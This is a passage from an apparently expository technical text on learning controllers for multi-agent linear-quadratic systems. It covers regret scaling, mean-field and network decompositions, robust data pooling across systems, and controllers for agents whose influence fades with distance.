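A good schedule keeps the learners from disrupting one another, but the number of unknown coefficients still grows with the square of the number of agents. The agents can avoid this growth only by using prior knowledge of the system, for example that they are all alike or that distant agents barely affect each other.

### How regret grows with the number of agents

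Suppose each of $n$ agents has $d_x$ state variables and $d_u$ inputs, and any agent may affect any other. The joint system then has $n^2d_x(d_x+d_u)$ unknown coefficients. With one state and one input per agent, this comes to 200 for ten agents and 20,000 for a hundred. The single-agent regret bound for Thompson sampling is of order $(d_x+d_u)\sqrt{d_xT}$, and the joint system has $n$ times as many states and inputs, so the bound becomes

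$$(nd_x+nd_u)\sqrt{nd_x\,T} = n^{1.5}\,(d_x+d_u)\sqrt{d_xT}.$$

With a hundred agents, the regret bound is 1,000 times larger than with one. Gagrani and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that optimism and certainty equivalence have the same problem. The lower bound of Simchowitz and Foster grows at the same rate, so a better general-purpose algorithm would not avoid this growth.

Part of this growth is natural, because a hundred agents incur about a hundred times the cost of one. But the regret per agent still grows like $\sqrt n$. The average excess cost per agent and step is of order $\sqrt{n/T}$, so a hundred agents must run a hundred times as long as a single agent to reach the same average.

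### Agents that interact only through averages

Gagrani and colleagues study mean-field teams, in which agents affect each other only through the averages of their states and inputs. The agents fall into types, and agents of the same type have the same dynamics. In their office building, the agents are rooms and the types are floors. With a single type, agent $i$ follows

$$x_i(t+1) = A\,x_i + B\,u_i + D\,\bar x + E\,\bar u + w_i,$$

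where $\bar x$ and $\bar u$ are the averages over all agents. The shared cost is

$$\bar x'\bar Q\bar x + \bar u'\bar R\bar u + \frac1n\sum_i\big(x_i'Qx_i + u_i'Ru_i\big).$$

However many agents there are, only four matrices are unknown.

To find the best rule, write each state as the average plus a deviation, $x_i = \bar x + \tilde x_i$, and do the same for the inputs and the noise. Averaging the equation over all agents gives the first line below, and subtracting the result from agent $i$'s equation gives the second:

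$$\bar x(t+1) = (A+D)\,\bar x + (B+E)\,\bar u + \bar w,$$
$$\tilde x_i(t+1) = A\,\tilde x_i + B\,\tilde u_i + \tilde w_i.$$

The coupling terms are the same for every agent, so they cancel in the second line. The cost splits as well. Its cross terms, such as $2\bar x'Q\tilde x_i$, add up to zero over the agents because the deviations do. This leaves two separate single-agent problems, each with its own Riccati equation. For the average, the matrices are $A+D$, $B+E$, $Q+\bar Q$ and $R+\bar R$. For the deviations, they are $A$, $B$, $Q$ and $R$. Call the resulting gains $K_{\text{avg}}$ and $K_{\text{dev}}$. The best rule is

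$$u_i = K_{\text{avg}}\,\bar x + K_{\text{dev}}\,(x_i-\bar x).$$

In the paper's simulations, $A=1$, $B=0.3$, $D=0.5$, $E=0.2$, $Q=\bar Q=R=1$ and $\bar R=0.5$. The gains are then $-1.918$ for the average and $-0.861$ for the deviations. An agent with state 3 in a team with average state 1 applies the control $-1.918 - 0.861\times 2 = -3.64$.

If each agent ignored the average and applied a gain of $-0.861$ to its own state, the average would be multiplied by $1.5 - 0.5\times0.861 = 1.07$ at every step and grow without limit. A stronger gain on their own states would keep a hundred agents stable, but the average cost would be at least 4.30 instead of 3.94.

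With several types of agents, the average system contains every type's average, and each type has its own deviation problem, so there are $k+1$ Riccati equations for $k$ types.

### Learning the two parts separately

The Thompson sampling algorithm of Gagrani and colleagues uses the same split, with one posterior distribution for the average system and one for the deviations of each type. With one type, the split loses no information, because $A$, $B$, $A+D$ and $B+E$ determine the original four matrices.

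The average system produces one data point per step, while the deviations produce one per agent. The algorithm uses only one of these per type. Let $\tilde z_i$ stack the deviations of agent $i$'s state and input, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the current belief. The algorithm picks the agent with the largest

$$\tilde z_i'\,\Sigma\,\tilde z_i,$$

which measures how uncertain the belief makes the prediction of that agent's next deviation. With one state and one input this is simply the agent farthest from the average, since all agents use the same gain. In a team of a hundred, its squared deviation is typically about seven times the mean, so one well-chosen step is worth about seven ordinary ones.

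The algorithm learns from the agent with the largest uncertainty mainly to make the proof work. Regret on agent $i$ depends on how uncertain the belief is in the directions that agent $i$ visits. If the algorithm always learned from agent 1, the proof could not bound the uncertainty in the directions the other agents visit. When it learns from the most uncertain agent, the bound for that agent applies to all of them. In simulations, learning from a fixed or random agent was clearly worse, and learning from all agents at once was slightly better but needs everyone's full data.

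Each belief has its own episodes. Under the rule of Ouyang and colleagues, an episode ends when the determinant of the covariance has halved or when the episode has lasted longer than the previous one. The gain for the average can therefore change while the gain for the deviations stays the same.

The Bayesian regret is at most of order

$$\big(\bar\sigma^2k^{1.5} + \tilde\sigma^2k\big)(d_x+d_u)\sqrt{d_xT},$$

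up to logarithmic factors. Here $\bar\sigma^2$ and $\tilde\sigma^2$ are the noise variances of the average and the deviations. The number of agents enters only through these variances. If each agent has independent noise of variance 1, the average has noise of variance $1/n$ and hardly moves, so the first term nearly vanishes. Noise that hits all agents together, such as the weather outside the building, does not average out, and the bound then grows like $k^{1.5}$. The theorem also assumes that the best gain for any candidate system shrinks the state of every other candidate at every step.

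The paper contrasts this bound with $n^{1.5}k^{1.5}\sqrt T$ for the unstructured method. This comparison overstates the gain because the mean-field cost is averaged over agents, while the factor $n^{1.5}$ applies to a cost summed over them. If both costs are averaged, the structure reduces the bound by a factor of $\sqrt n$, or 10 for 100 agents.

The experiment used one type of agent, one state per agent, 500 runs and $T=5000$. The structured method's regret grew like $\sqrt T$ and fell slightly towards a limit as agents were added, while the unstructured method's regret rose with the number of agents. The structured method worked in that comparison even though the candidate systems violated the stability assumption. But the agents were identical, which is the most favourable case.

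### Who has to know the averages

In the basic version of the method, a coordinator observes every agent's state, does all the learning and sets every input.

Gagrani and colleagues also sketch a distributed version. The agents of each type exchange messages to compute their average and to find the agent whose data the learner should use. The type's learner sends the average to the learner for the average system, which returns a gain. The type's learner then sends its agents the average, this gain and its own gain, and each agent computes its input. The averages must be sent at every step, while the gains change only when an episode ends. With several types, each agent also needs the other types' averages, which the sketch leaves out. Computing an average through neighbours takes several rounds of messages, and the regret theorem assumes that the averages are exact.

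The agents might not need separate learners. If every agent receives the averages and the chosen agent's data, and all share a random seed, each can run the whole algorithm itself. With one type, one state and one input per agent, each agent would store 12 numbers, compared with 60,000 for the unstructured model with a hundred agents. This variant is a suggestion and has no published analysis.

### Networks with a known pattern of influence

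Averages treat all agents of a type equally, but in a power grid or a traffic network some agents matter more to each other than others do. Sudhakara, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable regret for learning to control network-coupled subsystems with unknown dynamics*, replace the averages with weighted sums:

$$x_i(t+1) = A\,x_i + B\,u_i + D\sum_j m_{ij}x_j + E\sum_j m_{ij}u_j + w_i.$$

The weights form a symmetric matrix $M$ that the learner knows. If all weights equal $1/n$, this is the mean-field team again.

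A symmetric matrix splits into eigenvectors, which are patterns of weights across the agents that $M$ only rescales. Let $v_\ell$ be such a pattern and $\lambda_\ell$ its nonzero eigenvalue, and define the weighted sum $s_\ell = \sum_i v_{\ell,i}\,x_i$. Multiplying agent $i$'s equation by $v_{\ell,i}$ and adding over all agents turns the coupling term into $\lambda_\ell D s_\ell$, so

$$s_\ell(t+1) = (A+\lambda_\ell D)\,s_\ell + (B+\lambda_\ell E)\,\sum_i v_{\ell,i}\,u_i + \text{noise}.$$

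Each pattern evolves on its own. The rest of an agent's state, after subtracting its share of all patterns, evolves according to $A$ and $B$ alone. If $M$ has $L$ nonzero eigenvalues, the designer solves $L+1$ small Riccati equations instead of one large one. This requires the cost to split along the same patterns, which it does if its weights are polynomials in $M$.

In the constructed two-agent example from the section on local controllers, each state has a coefficient of 0.5 on itself and 0.4 on the other. The sum of the states therefore has a coefficient of 0.9 on itself, and the difference has 0.1. The best average costs for these two patterns are 1.484 and 1.005, which add up to the 2.489 that the two agents achieve when each sees both states.

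The learning algorithm keeps one belief per pattern and one for the remainder. When the cost is summed over agents, its regret is of order $n(d_x+d_u)\sqrt{d_xT}$, so the regret per agent no longer grows with $n$. The constant in the bound depends on the network's shape. In a test network with two patterns and eigenvalues $\pm\rho$, this constant is $n + 2\rho^2$. For $\rho=0.1$, it is 4.02 with four agents and about 100 with a hundred. For $\rho=10$, it is 204 and 300. Simulations with 4 to 100 agents followed the same trend.

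Since the learner knows the eigenvalues, it could compute the models of all the other patterns from those of one pattern and the remainder, but it learns each separately. A more important limitation is that the learner must know $M$. For a hundred agents, a symmetric $M$ has 5,050 separate entries, so a team that had to learn $M$ would lose most of the benefit. The agents must also have identical $A$ and $B$, and as in the basic mean-field method, an operator sees all states and sets all inputs.

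### Pooling data from separate systems

In a fleet of similar drones, each drone is its own system with its own cost, and none affects another. There is no joint system to learn, but pooling the drones' data still improves the estimates. With $H$ identical systems, the estimation term in the first section's balance shrinks from $1/\sigma^2$ to $1/(H\sigma^2)$, so each system's regret falls from order $\sqrt T$ to order $\sqrt{T/H}$. With 25 systems, each one's regret falls to a fifth. *Regret Analysis of Multi-task Representation Learning for Linear-Quadratic Adaptive Control* gets the same rate for systems that share only a set of basis matrices and combine them with different weights, provided each system's weights are easy to identify.

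Pooling also exposes every system to faulty data from the others. Fallah, Toso and Anderson (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Multitask Adaptive Control*, published in November 2025, allow some participants to send arbitrary updates. Each system starts with a known stabilising gain and works in periods that double in length. In each period:

1. It applies its current gain plus exploration noise.
2. It joins the cluster whose model best predicts its data.
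3. It sends a proposed correction to that model to a trusted server.
4. The server combines the corrections with a rule that resists outliers, such as a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values before averaging.
5. The system computes its next gain from the resulting model by certainty equivalence.

With $m$ honest systems in a cluster, each honest system's regret is of order

$$\sqrt{d_u^2d_xT\Big(\frac1m+\lambda^2d_x\Big)} + (1+\lambda)^2\varepsilon^2T,$$

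leaving out smaller terms. Here $\varepsilon$ bounds the differences between the cluster's systems, and $\lambda$ measures how far corrupted updates can pull the result. For the trimmed mean, $\lambda$ is roughly the ratio of corrupted to honest systems.

Fallah and colleagues conclude that pooling keeps its benefit if this ratio is small. For example, if robots have three states and there is one corrupted robot for every ten honest ones, then, ignoring constants, each of 20 honest robots has 28% of the regret it would have alone, compared with 22% if none were corrupted. The formula also implies that adding more robots in the same proportion can never bring each honest robot's regret below 17% of what it would have alone.

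Uncorrupted systems must be a majority in each cluster, since otherwise no rule could identify the correct model. Corrupted systems must report their cluster correctly, and the first estimates must be good enough to sort the systems correctly. In simulations with unicycle robots, regret still grew more slowly than $T$ when 10%, 20% or 30% of the systems were corrupted.

The last term grows in proportion to $T$, so pooling eventually does more harm than good if the systems differ at all. Ignoring constants, $\varepsilon^2T$ exceeds the $\sqrt T$ of a system learning alone after about $1/\varepsilon^4$ steps, which is 10,000 for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 160,000 for $\varepsilon=0.05$. A system could therefore pool data early and rely on its own later.

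### When the agents are only roughly alike

Real agents in a team also differ. Sudhakara and colleagues left the case of approximately identical agents to future work. In the mean-field example, suppose that the team is very large, there is no common noise, and half of the agents have $A = 1.1$ and half have $A = 0.9$. If all agents use the rule for $A = 1$, the average cost is 0.36 (8.7%) above the best possible. With 1.05 and 0.95, it is 0.07 (1.8%) above. The loss grows roughly with the square of the difference, as it does with estimation errors.

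A theorem by Liu bounds the regret of a single controller that sees the whole state. If the true system is within a small distance $r$ of a known nominal one, keeping the nominal system's best gain gives regret of at most order $1+Tr^2$ over $T$ steps. The regret is therefore at most order $\sqrt T$ when $r$ is no more than $T^{-1/4}$. The distance is measured over the whole system, so a hundred agents that are each off by 0.01 are together off by 0.1, which equals $T^{-1/4}$ for $T=10{,}000$. The theorem does not cover a team that has to learn the nominal system first.

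The designer can also divide the agents into more types. Going from one type to two doubles the bound of Gagrani and colleagues without common noise and multiplies it by 2.8 with common noise. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) describes a related trade-off for agents with individual costs. Smaller groups contain more similar agents, but averages over fewer agents are less predictable. When the agents do fall into finitely many types, *Mean-Field Systems with Heterogeneous Subteams* (2026) proves for a broad class of teams, not only linear ones, that some optimal joint policy treats agents of the same type alike and needs only the distribution of states within each type. It leaves learning to later work.

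*Steady-State Approximation Error of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models* (2026) studies how accurate the averaged model is when agents have finitely many possible states. If the agents are identical, the key condition for accuracy is that the averaged system is exponentially stable. If they differ, the analysis also requires that behaviour varies only to a limited degree between types and that the equilibrium shifts only gradually as the mix of types changes.

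Measuring the difference between two systems by comparing $A$ and $B$ directly can be too pessimistic, because systems with different coefficients may behave alike under the same gain, like the indistinguishable pair in the first section. *Policy Gradient Bounds in Multitask LQR* (2025) therefore compares systems under the shared controller and finds much tighter bounds for sets of six pendulum and six unicycle tasks. *Multitask LQG Control* (2026) extends this to noisy partial observations, where the differences between systems again limit how well one controller can perform.

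Systems that differ only in their noise have the same best gain, because the Riccati equation does not contain the noise. *Personalized Rollout Allocation for Federated LQR Policy Optimization under Heterogeneous Process Noise* (2026) confirms that this difference causes no error when the systems learn a common gain by gradient steps.

### When influence fades with distance

Agents can also reduce the unknowns without being alike, if each is strongly affected only by its neighbours. In a constructed example, twelve agents in a ring follow

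$$x_i(t+1) = 0.5\,x_i + 0.2\,(x_{i-1}+x_{i+1}) + u_i + w_i,$$

with noise of variance 1 and a cost of $x_i^2+u_i^2$ each. The best rule uses all twelve states, but the gains fall quickly with distance. They are $-0.280$ on the agent's own state, $-0.121$ on each neighbour's, $-0.007$ at two steps and $-0.0008$ at three.

| States each agent uses | Average cost per agent |
|---|---|
| All twelve | 1.1884 |
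| Its own and its two neighbours' | 1.1886 |
| Only its own | 1.267 |

An agent that knows this structure also has to estimate only four coefficients for its own state, instead of 24.

*Spatiotemporal Response Decay for Near-Optimal Distributed LQR via System Level Synthesis* (Zhou and Matias, 2026) proves that this holds in general for networks with local coupling. Under the best centralised controller, the effects of a disturbance to one agent shrink exponentially with time, and also with distance beyond how far the coupling could have carried them by then. A designer can therefore drop the small responses and keep a controller in which each agent uses only recent signals from nearby agents. The resulting loss grows with the square of the size of the dropped responses.

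A communication range and memory of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ are enough to keep the loss per agent below $\varepsilon$, regardless of the network's size. This requires that the number of agents within a given distance grows polynomially with that distance, as on a grid. In a branching tree, the number grows exponentially and can outweigh the decay. The network must also not become harder to stabilise as it grows, and the designer must know the dynamics.

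Less is known about learning such controllers. *On the Optimal Control of Network LQR with Spatially-Exponential Decaying Structure* (2022) showed that cutting off distant gains is nearly optimal, with a decay rate that worsens slowly as the network grows. It left learning these controllers from data as an open problem. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Linear-Quadratic Control of Networks* (2024) addresses this problem for unknown dynamics and costs that depend only on each agent's own state and input. In *Distributed Policy Gradient for Linear Quadratic Networked Control with Limited Communication Range* (2024), each agent estimates its gradient from a limited neighbourhood, which works if the coupling is weak enough or the network sparse enough. Such approximations matter most in well-connected networks, where the exact decomposition by Syed and Bai does not reduce what must be estimated.

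With a fixed range, a constant loss of $\varepsilon$ per step adds $\varepsilon T$ to the regret. To keep this within order $\sqrt T$, $\varepsilon$ must shrink like $1/\sqrt T$, and by the result of Zhou and Matias the range must then grow like $\log T$. In the ring, going from 10,000 steps to a million would need at most one more neighbour on each side. No regret bound appears to exist yet for agents that estimate only their own neighbourhood and widen it at this rate.
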